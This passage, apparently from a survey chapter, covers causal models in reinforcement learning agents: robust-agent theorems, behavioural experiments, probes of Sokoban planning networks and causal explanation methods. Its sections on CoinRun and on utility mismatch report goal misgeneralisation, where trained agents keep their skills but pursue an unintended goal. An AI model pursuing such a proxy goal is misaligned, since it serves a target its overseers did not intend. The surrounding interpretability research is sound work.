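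The algorithm can also handle tasks with many steps and incomplete observations. Ceriscioli and Mohan include each variable twice, once for each of two successive time steps, and treat the earlier action as part of the environment. LearnCID can then recover causal links within a time step, which a transition function may not determine, as well as links from one step to the next. These links apply to the whole task only if the environment's rules stay the same over time. For example, data from two days in the rainy season might suggest that an irrigation system has no effect, because the soil was already saturated.

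If several agents share an environment, an observer may need only one robust agent to recover the causal model, as long as the others follow fixed policies. The observer can then use the model to compute the best policies for the other agents.

The workshop version covers only agents that are optimal after every shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on an extension to agents that make mistakes. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables because the algorithm goes through combinations of their values. Twenty yes/no variables have more than a million combinations.

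### New goals and new environments

An agent that pursues new goals in a fixed environment needs to know what its actions lead to. To adapt to new environments, it also needs to know which parts of its old knowledge still apply. For example, after someone tapes over the lamp, the robot can no longer believe both that the power is on 80% of the time and that the power is on only when the lamp is lit, and the wiring determines which belief it should give up.

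The *causal hierarchy theorem*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, states that in almost all environments, each level of Pearl's hierarchy contains information that the levels below it do not determine.

The robust-agent theorem shows that the best decisions under all interventions determine the full set of interventional probabilities, even though each decision shows only which option is better. Knowing how to act optimally after every local change is therefore equivalent to knowing the whole second level of the causal hierarchy (Causal Incentives, 2024, talk slides).

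A transition function is in between, because it covers the agent's own actions but not necessarily changes from other sources. Richens and colleagues see this as a hint of an "agential" version of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt's theorems support this for single decisions. Optimal policies for all changes to the environment determine the causal model, and that model gives the optimal policy for any new goal. The reverse does not hold in general, as the two wirings illustrate.

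The boundary depends on what the agent can do. If the robot had an arm and a roll of tape, covering the lamp would be one of its actions, and the transition function would have to include the result. Pursuing enough goals could then reveal the wiring too. The more variables an agent can control directly, the less the two kinds of generalisation differ.

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what observations alone can establish, so it does not by itself imply that robust agents need causal models. An agent may learn from its own interventions or benefit from assumptions built into its design. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that an agent could make good decisions without knowing the answer to every interventional question. Richens and Everitt's proof rules this out for the full set of local interventions.

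Their result also implies that no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every such change if the training data and the assumptions built into the learner do not determine the causal model. Records in which the lamp and the power always go on together cannot prepare the robot for the tape, however many there are, but a few records in which the bulb had burned out could be enough.

### How realistic are the conditions?

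The agent is in effect told what has changed, which is rarely true outside experiments. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier. An agent that could cope without this information could ignore it when given it, so it must have learned at least as much as an agent that is told. This reasoning is sound, but often no agent can cope without being told. The robot should take the detour when q is 0.5 and press when q is 0.9, but the lamp is dark in both cases, so the robot cannot be right both times without knowing q. An agent can sometimes infer the change from what it observes, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a way to plan under uncertainty about the change.

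However, telling the robot about a change does not reveal the causal model. The message "there is tape over the lamp" contains no information about the power, so the robot has to work out for itself whether the tape affects it.

The number of changes is a more serious problem. A yes/no variable has four possible rules: leave it alone, reverse it, or fix it at either value. Two such variables have 16 combinations of rules, and 20 have about a trillion, not counting mixtures. The proof uses only some of these, but it requires interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Nobody could test a household robot or a medical system this thoroughly, and an agent that fails after a few of these changes does not meet the theorem's conditions.

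"Almost all" environments means that the theorem would hold with probability one for an environment whose probabilities and utilities were drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Richens and Everitt give an exception in which one variable affects only the spread of another and not its average. Since the agent maximises expected utility, its choices are the same whatever the first variable's value. Such exact coincidences may be rare in nature, but engineers often try to produce them. A voltage regulator, for example, should keep changes in the supply from reaching the button. Real regulators are imperfect, so the supply still has a small effect, but the choices of an agent with even a little regret may not reveal it.

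The observer also needs to know the environment's variables and the agent's utility function. A mistake about the utility leads to a mistake about the environment. If the robot valued the detour at 0.7, it would switch at q = 0.875. An observer who believed the value was 0.6 would then conclude that the power is on 69% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. This is a particular problem for trained agents, which may not pursue exactly what their designers intended.

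When the conditions hold, this method produces a graph of named variables with a probability table for each, which people can inspect and correct piece by piece, whereas P-learning usually produces another neural network. Richens and Everitt suggest extracting such models from systems that control processes people don't yet fully understand, such as fusion plasmas. The observer would still have to choose the variables, which may be the hardest part when the process is poorly understood.

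### What less robust agents reveal

Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove a theorem about this. In the lamp example, we can work out what an observer would learn from an optimal robot:

| Changes the robot handles optimally | What its choices reveal |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the power is on at least 60% of the time when the lamp is lit, and when it is dark |
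| Power forced on or cut | Nothing further, because the utility function already determines the best choice |
| Tape over the lamp | Whether the power is on at least 60% of the time when there is tape over the lamp |
| Mixtures of tape alone and tape with the power forced on or cut | The exact probability that the power is on when there is tape over the lamp |
| All mixtures of local interventions | The direction of the arrow and all the probabilities |

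The first row requires only a correlation, and a robot trained on the operator's records could meet it. The second row shows that an agent can adapt to a large change without revealing any new causal knowledge. The tape is a much smaller change but more informative, because the two wirings require different choices.

If an engineer already knows that one of the two wirings is correct, the robot's choice after one application of tape shows which one. Pressing implies the first wiring, and taking the detour implies the second. Without that knowledge, the choice shows only whether a probability is above or below 0.6.

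An engineer who cares about one causal link therefore needs only a change after which the competing hypotheses imply different best actions, and good reason to believe that the agent chooses well after that change. The agent need not be robust to everything else. It is hard to check whether the agent chooses well when nobody knows the right answer. If the robot presses the button after someone has taped over the lamp, it may have learned that the power does not depend on the lamp, or it may press the button regardless of how the lamp looks.

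## How do researchers test what a trained policy knows?

A robot that presses the button despite the tape may understand the wiring or may just ignore lamps. To find out which, an experimenter can remove the tape and wait until the lamp goes dark by itself. A robot that ignores lamps will still press the button, while one that understands the wiring will take the detour. Researchers can also look inside the robot's network for something that tracks the power. Both approaches are difficult because researchers must separate two things that always occur together in normal use before they can tell which one the agent relies on.

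### Six questions about behaviour

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, study agents purely from the outside. Their simulator can rewind an episode, change one thing and let the agent carry on from there. They trained small agents in grid worlds and used them to illustrate six questions that an analyst might ask:

| Question | Behaviour in normal use | Experiment | Result |
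|---|---|---|---|
| Do rewards guide the agent? | Two agents reliably find a reward pill in a maze | Move the pill | One of them now finds it only about half the time |
| Does the agent use its internal memory? | Two agents, one without a memory, follow a cue they saw earlier | Push the agent to the opposite wall | The agent without a memory goes the right way at most 11% of the time |
| Does its skill generalise? | An agent finds rewards in the south of a room | Move the reward | It succeeds 71% of the time in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north |
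| What would it have done otherwise? | An unknown agent picks a red pill when one gate is open | Compare it with agents whose preferences are known | It would almost certainly have picked red with the other gate open |
| Which mechanism drives the behaviour? | A red and a blue agent nearly always move the same way | Force the red agent to go left | If the blue agent goes right, it is the leader with a probability of 82% |
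| Through which pathway does a cause act? | Two agents reach a reward behind a door that may need a key | Set the state of the door, and whether the agent takes the key | The door affects only one agent's decision to fetch the key |

Researchers cannot answer these questions by observation alone because at least two explanations fit the same recordings. In the clearest case, the red and blue agents move together, and the probability that blue is the leader stays at 50% however often an observer watches them.

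Recordings can also be misleading. One agent in the key experiment tended to leave the key behind only when the door was already open, so it reached the reward about as often without the key (99% of the time) as with it (97%). When the experimenters prevented it from taking the key, its success rate fell to 50%.

The question about what an agent would have done is different, because the analysts did not intervene on the unknown agent. To answer it, they assumed that this agent resembled the ones they had trained themselves. Déletang and colleagues point out that such claims are not meaningful without a suitable comparison group.

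### An agent that follows the floor

In the maze experiment, a corridor ends in a junction, with a pill at the left or right end. The floor is grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where one floor always went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

The experimenters first watched both agents in mazes like those agent A knew, and then set the location of the pill independently of the floor. The probabilities of going left in these two situations are

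P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

where the sums run over the two kinds of floor. Only the weights differ, as with the misleading log of the closed door. In the first equation, the floor that matches a pill on the left gets all the weight. In the second, each kind of floor gets about half. An agent that looks only at the floor should therefore score close to 1 on the first and close to 0.5 on the second.

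| Probability of | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Going left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Going right when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Going left when the experimenters put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Going right when the experimenters put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Going left when the experimenters lay the "left" floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
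| Going right when the experimenters lay the "right" floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The paper's description and its results disagree about which floor went with which side, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

Moving the pill showed that something else was guiding agent A, but did not identify it. The floor was an obvious candidate because the maze was so simple. Déletang and colleagues expect that finding such a factor will generally be much harder, and they do not know how to automate the search.

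In a better-known example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

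Unlike imitation learners, the CoinRun agents learned from their own actions, and they correctly learned that running to the right caused a reward in training. But that did not establish whether the reward depended on reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. The two always happened together in training, so agents were never penalised for pursuing the wrong one.

### How far can records of behaviour go?

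Researchers would only think to move the coin if they already suspected that it mattered. An observer could instead try to predict what an agent will do in a new environment from enough records of its behaviour in the old one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out when this is possible under assumptions that favour the observer. It assumes that the agent always picks the action that looks best according to its internal causal model, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about the effects of every available action in the training environment. It also assumes that the observer knows these effects and the agent's goal.

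In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Normally, 40% of patients recover on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything observed so far. In one, 20% of these patients would recover on treatment 0 and 80% on treatment 1, while in the other, 80% would recover on treatment 0 and 40% on treatment 1. The AI could have learned either model, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

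The uncertainty comes from the patients whose blood pressure the second drug changes. For 40% of patients, blood pressure is at level 1 anyway, so the drug changes nothing. All of these patients recover on treatment 1 and half recover on treatment 0, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. The drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%, and no record shows how they would then respond. They could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6 to that advantage, so the total is between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the known advantage were larger than 0.6, the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes.

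Records from several environments can narrow the range. But if the AI is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. Prediction is also harder if the AI has learned a different goal from the intended one. Bellot and colleagues show that some prediction is still possible if the two goals are closely correlated, but not if their relationship is unknown. Someone who assumed that the CoinRun agents were trying to collect coins would have predicted the wrong behaviour with great confidence.

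Counterfactual beliefs are harder still to infer. Under one common definition, a decision is unfair to a patient if its outcome would have been different had the patient belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never conclude from the AI's behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's proof that an agent's choices can reveal a causal model. The proof assumes an observer who can watch the agent respond to a large set of changes, whereas the observer here sees the agent in only a few environments.

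### Reading a network's activations

Two agents that behave identically may still differ inside, so it can help to examine a network's *activations*, the numbers that its units produce as it runs. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest score:

score of k = wₖ · g

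Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights, one for each activation.

To find out whether the robot's network represents the state of the power supply, an engineer could record the network's activations at thousands of time steps, label each recording "on" or "off", and train a probe to predict the labels. Even a perfect score would prove little, because the lamp is lit whenever the power is on, so a network that represented only the lamp would give the same result. The engineer would have to test the probe on recordings from a robot with tape over its lamp.

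The probe may also compute the answer itself. If the camera image shows the lamp, a powerful enough probe could learn to find it in almost any activations that preserve the image. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes that receive the network's raw input.

Much of this method comes from work on board games. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Using probes, they could recover the state of the board from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. In a follow-up, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes were enough if the labels distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Karvonen (2024) reported similar results for a language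 model trained on chess games.

A network could, however, keep track of every disc without representing what a move would do to them. Jenner and colleagues (2024) came closer to finding such a representation in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose network showed signs of looking ahead to later moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out that the chess study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. They tested for this ability in an agent that plays Sokoban.

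### An agent that plans box routes

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used a version with an 8 × 8 grid.

Their agent uses DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned by a model-free method on 900,000 levels and solved 97.3% of a separate test set. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs all three layers in sequence three times. Bush and colleagues call each pass a *tick*. The network also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier computations.

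Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a plan might take the form of two concepts for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels, labelled every square according to what happened later, and trained linear probes to predict the labels. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square, so it had just 160 weights.

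The probes on a square's activations did far better than probes given the square's raw contents. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a square's activations can draw on the whole board after a few ticks. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores its predictions for each square at the corresponding position.

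Results from the same method suggest that the agent stores a map of routes rather than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". If it stored a list, probes should have been able to read its action several steps ahead. Probes for these future actions received all the activations in a layer and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, so they could watch the routes develop from tick to tick. The arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the first route took a box through a corridor that the box would have blocked. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues see this as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but acknowledge that this part of their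 analysis is qualitative.

The plans also improved with time. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, the probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly accurately over those ticks.

### Changing the plan

None of this proves that the agent uses the routes. Bush and colleagues therefore changed them by adding a probe's weights for the desired answer to the activations at a square:

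new g = g + wₖ

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

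| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes succeeded surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely between sets of weights. Apparently, almost any disturbance to the network can steer the agent away from the short route. But the probe weights worked much better in every comparison, and with them the arrows on the board also showed the long route.

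The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues show this result for the main agent only in a chart, but they give figures for two variants. With five steps of standing still, a network with one layer and nine ticks solved an additional 0.8% of medium-difficulty levels, and a network with nine layers and one tick solved an additional 5.3%. During training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as the readable plans. That is consistent with the plans producing the benefit, but an agent improves in many ways during training, so the timing is weaker evidence than the interventions.

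The nine-layer network also illustrates the difference between containing knowledge and using it. Probes for box routes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but changing the routes worked much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that later layers contain a copy of the plan that no longer affects the box's route.

### Harder levels and a habit of pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of agent at about the same time as Bush and colleagues. The two papers share an author, and the probe design comes partly from Bush and colleagues' paper. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their interventions at thousands of moments in difficult standard levels rather than in specially built ones. The table shows each probe's F1 score for predicting the future (100 is perfect) and how often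 changing the activations changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The last column counts an intervention as successful if at least one of the possible alternatives worked.

| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Average success of interventions | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
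| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing the activations it read hardly affected the agent. Prediction scores alone would have overstated how much of this information the agent uses. However, an intervention can fail even when the agent uses the concept. The researchers changed the activations at only one square, so the rest of the network still contained the old plan. Weak changes often had no effect, and strong ones could make the agent act at random.

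Taufeeque and colleagues also investigated why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles occurred in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor, and the plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They conclude that the agent usually walks in circles to gain time for planning. The experiment supports this conclusion much better than the recordings and probes could have alone.

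It is less clear whether the agent searches for the best plan. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a stored value for each candidate plan or a mechanism for comparing such values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete plans and pick the best. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates plans is compatible with this, because a network can improve a single plan step by step without comparing it with another.

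### From probes to the weights themselves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found the plan without needing probes. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network by hand. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer stores for every square. They identified 59 *path channels*, which contain the plan directly. For example, a high value in a "push right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

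When the researchers erased the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

Changing the channels for box movements redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than the earlier probe for boxes. For the agent's own movements, changing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. In their view, a probe therefore finds a representation that is predictive but not necessarily causal. This is the same problem as in the robot's lamp example, but inside the network.

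The researchers then examined the connections between the channels. Some connections extend a route by one square in the direction of the push, either forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes remained active.

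This is the strongest evidence so far that a model-free agent can learn and use part of a transition function. The connections encode where a box ends up after each push, and the network relies on them to build its plans. Strengthening them by a factor of 1.4 enabled the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The main analysis covers one network, but similar mechanisms appeared in four others.

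The network's knowledge of cause and effect is still limited. A push in Sokoban always has the same result, so there are no probabilities to learn, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The study therefore cannot show whether similar training would teach a network how reliable a button is, or which way the wiring runs between a lamp and a power supply.

The analysis also showed that the agent's preference among routes differs from the training reward. The agent loses some reward with every step, but its path channels do not represent the length of a route. It normally takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. Someone who knew only that the agent usually takes short routes would be unlikely to predict this.

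### Tests on less orderly agents

Richens and colleagues warn that tests of whether an agent behaves consistently with an edited representation risk being circular. To predict what the agent will do after an edit, a researcher has to assume how it uses the representation. If the prediction fails, the researcher may conclude that the edit failed or that the representation was the wrong one, and keep looking until the behaviour matches the prediction. This objection applies less to the Sokoban results than to most, because the researchers specified an unusual route in advance and the analysis of the connections supports the same conclusion in a different way.

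The Sokoban agent was also unusually easy to study, because its activations have the same layout as the board and people who know the game can guess what a plan might look like. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar plans in a more ordinary type of network that played Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. An agent that books travel on the web has no board to match with its activations, and researchers can use a probe to find only the concepts they think to look for.

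Experiments on behaviour are easier to transfer to other agents because they do not depend on how an agent works inside. Déletang and colleagues suggest that their approach would also suit language models, but they expect the right hypotheses and interventions to be harder to find. This is harder still for actions in the real world, where an experimenter cannot rewind the episode and try again.

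## Can a causal explanation be drawn from a trained policy?

Experiments on a trained agent produce measurements that a specialist has to interpret. Several groups have instead tried to explain to users, in a readable form, why an agent acts as it does, without changing its policy. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls these methods *post hoc*, in contrast to *intrinsic* methods, which make the agent itself readable.

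A readable account may describe the environment ("pressing the button opens the door"), the computation behind the action ("pressing had the higher value") or only the policy's outputs ("at a closed door, the robot presses"). An account is *faithful* if it is true of whatever it claims to explain. A causal explanation can seem faithful merely because it is right about the environment. "The robot pressed because pressing opens the door" is a claim about the robot, and it can be false even if pressing does open the door.

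### A causal graph drawn by hand

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain the behaviour of model-free agents with an *action influence model*. This is a structural causal model in which every arrow belongs to an action. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. The method has three steps:

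1. A person draws the graph, specifying which variables influence which others under each action.
2. While the agent trains, a program fits a regression to each of these links, using the agent's recorded experience. One regression, for example, predicts the number of supply depots after the agent builds one.
3. When a user asks about an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward.

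The chain of arrows can be long, so the answer to a "why" question includes only the first and last links. For a "why not" question, the program uses the regressions to simulate the conditions under which the other action would have been the right choice, and reports how they differ from the actual situation. In one example, a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, but the simulated conditions for building barracks include three. The program answers that the agent built supply depots to have more of them, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

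Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the regressions could predict the agent's next action, assuming the agent takes the action with the largest predicted effect. With linear regression, accuracy ranged from 57% for a simulated walking robot to 95% for StarCraft II. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes this accuracy as poor.

They then tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, and three of the groups also received explanations. Everyone then watched eight more clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

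| Explanation | Mean score | p-value compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | – |

The causal explanations also beat the explanations that only listed variables (p = 0.034), and participants found them more complete and satisfying. But they did not significantly increase trust in the agent.

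The study shows that causal explanations help people predict what an agent will do, but not that the explanations give the agent's reasons, because someone who learns the rules of StarCraft II from a causal graph can probably predict any sensible player better. A person supplies the graph and the regressions are fitted to recorded transitions, so the explanation doesn't use the policy's own network.

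### Learning the graph from experience

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) remove the need for a hand-drawn graph. They assume that the state variables are known and that variables at the next time step do not affect one another. Their program draws an arrow from a present variable to a future one if the first still helps to predict the second when all other present variables are known. It then trains networks to predict each future variable from its direct causes. The networks also calculate how much each cause matters under a given action. The user receives a *causal chain* that traces an action's effects over several time steps to the rewards.

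In a test environment with deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the causal dependencies. A version that skipped the search for arrows and relied on the networks' weights instead recovered 90.0%. In StarCraft II, that version produced the false explanation that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time.

In most of these experiments, the agent used the causal model to learn its policy. The exception was a simulated lunar lander, for which Yu and colleagues explained an existing policy after recording 150,000 steps of its behaviour with some added noise. They obtained a plausible causal chain in which the engines change the lander's velocities, and the velocities change its angle and distance from the target.

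The program found no causes for the variable that records whether the lander has come to rest, because the policy provided too little evidence about it. Yu and colleagues conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. This doesn't follow, since an agent may pursue an outcome that it rarely reaches. In StarCraft II, the graph also lacked an arrow from the number of workers to the agent's income, although more workers do increase income. Yu and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration. A missing arrow can therefore mean either that there is no effect or that there is too little data.

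The assumption that variables at the next time step don't affect one another also rules out some real causes. If an opening door switches on a lamp within the same step, the graph can contain arrows from the button to the door and from the button to the lamp, but not from the door to the lamp.

*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not assume a causal graph but needs a model that predicts future states. The method uses this model to sample alternative courses of events, then uses the samples to identify and rank the causes of a decision. In a later version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), people rated the explanations as highly as good ones written by other participants.

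### Causes inside the computation

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) builds a causal model of the computation that produces a policy. For an agent that plans with a known MDP, the model's variables are the rewards, transition probabilities, state values and chosen actions, and the Bellman equation links them. Nothing has to be learned, because the planner already stores all these quantities.

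A variable counts as a cause of an action if changing it would change the action. Sometimes this works only if certain other variables change too. In that case, the original action must still be the agent's choice when the other variables change but the candidate cause does not. If W is the set of other variables that have to change, the *responsibility* of the cause is

1 / (1 + number of variables in W)

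A cause has a responsibility of 1 if it requires no additional changes, and 1/2 if it requires one. The program puts the selected causes into a sentence template for the user.

In two user studies by Nashed and colleagues, participants strongly preferred explanations from the researchers' system to those from other systems. But people may also prefer a plausible explanation that is false.

### Why press and not go?

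An action influence model can explain why the robot at the closed door presses the button instead of trying to go through. In the model, pressing has an arrow to "door open", and going has an arrow from "door open" to "in the next room", which brings the reward. Going would be the right choice only if the door were open. The explanation is therefore "because pressing makes it more likely that the door is open, and the goal is to be in the next room".

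This explanation describes the environment correctly, but a robot that presses the button at every opportunity, even when the door is already open, would get the same explanation at the closed door.

The method of Nashed and colleagues starts from the numbers in the Bellman equation. Going into the closed door never gets the robot through. If it did so with probability c, we would have

Q(closed, go) = c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0.790

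This is more than 0.878, the value of pressing, when c is above about 0.42. Changing c alone can change the robot's choice, so the fact that a closed door blocks the robot is a cause with responsibility 1.

The button's reliability has less responsibility, 1/2, because it is a cause only with one additional change, to c. With a worn-out button that works one time in ten, pressing is still worth more than going (0.474 compared with 0.426). If c were also 0.1, the robot would go, since going would be worth 0.526 and pressing 0.516. With c at 0.1 and the button working normally, the robot would still press. The best short answer is "because a closed door does not let the robot through".

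If the robot plans with these probabilities, the answer describes its computation. A robot trained by Q-learning may have the same Q-values without ever having stored c. For that robot, the answer explains only how training led to its behavior. It would have learned to go if closed doors had let it through half the time during training, but if they start doing so today, it will at first keep pressing.

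Nashed and colleagues point out that a neural network trained as a policy does not explicitly represent rewards, transitions or values, and conclude that no explanation system can access them. That conclusion seems too strong for agents with Q-values, since P-learning can extract a transition model from those. But extracting a model would not show that the agent uses it. For most policy networks, the method of Nashed and colleagues can identify only the state features that an action depends on, such as the door being closed.

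### Turning a policy into rules

*Distillation* trains a simple model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, to imitate a more complex policy. One algorithm, VIPER, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). It assumes access to the policy and its Q-values, and works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
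2. Fit a decision tree to a sample of these records. States where a mistake could be costly are more likely to be in the sample. The cost is V(s) minus the lowest Q-value in that state.
3. Run the tree, and record which action the original policy would have taken in each state that the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the others and repeat steps 2 and 3. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

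The third step is necessary because a tree that makes mistakes can end up in states that the original policy rarely visits. The trees performed as well as the original networks on small control tasks, including a simplified version of the video game Pong.

However, a tree that has to stay small can perform worse than the policy. Suppose the button has power throughout 80% of episodes and none in the rest, and a lamp shows whether it has power. When the lamp is lit, pressing always opens the door and is worth 0.9. When the lamp is dark, the robot takes a detour worth 0.6. A tree with one question can check whether the door is open, but it can't also check the lamp. If it always presses at a closed door, it matches the policy's first action in 80% of episodes. In the others, it presses forever and earns nothing, so the average value at the closed door drops from 0.84 to 0.72.

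Each useless press lowers the return by only 0.06, because a robot that took the detour at the next step would still get 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But the tree repeats the mistake at every step, and the discounted losses add up to 0.6. The share of actions on which a tree and a policy agree can therefore be a poor guide to how well the tree performs.

Adding a second question to the tree, about the lamp, removes the loss. The tree then contains the rule "if the door is closed and the lamp is lit, press". This rule accurately describes the policy's outputs but, like Feliu's generated BDI plans, omits the effect of pressing. The same tree would still be best if the button worked only one time in five when the lamp was lit.

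### Intentions without stored intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its intentions, so a person can look them up. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention causally, so the concept also applies to systems that don't store intentions. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good, provided it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

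For policies, the condition is that there is an alternative policy such that

expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcomes in Y guaranteed

"Guaranteed" means that these outcomes turn out as they would have under the actual policy. The set Y must be minimal, meaning that removing any outcome would break the condition. Ward and colleagues also restrict the guarantee to circumstances in which the outcome matters, which excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway.

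At the closed door, pressing the button is worth 0.878 and going is worth 0.790. Suppose the door now opens whenever a press would have opened it, even if the robot goes instead. Going is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.790 = 0.878, the same as pressing, so the robot intends to open the door. If the button also beeps, guaranteeing the beep would leave the value of going at 0.790, so the beep is only a side effect.

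This calculation requires the agent's own causal model and utility function, which observers usually don't have. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, in which an observer fixes an outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and chooses the original policy over the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

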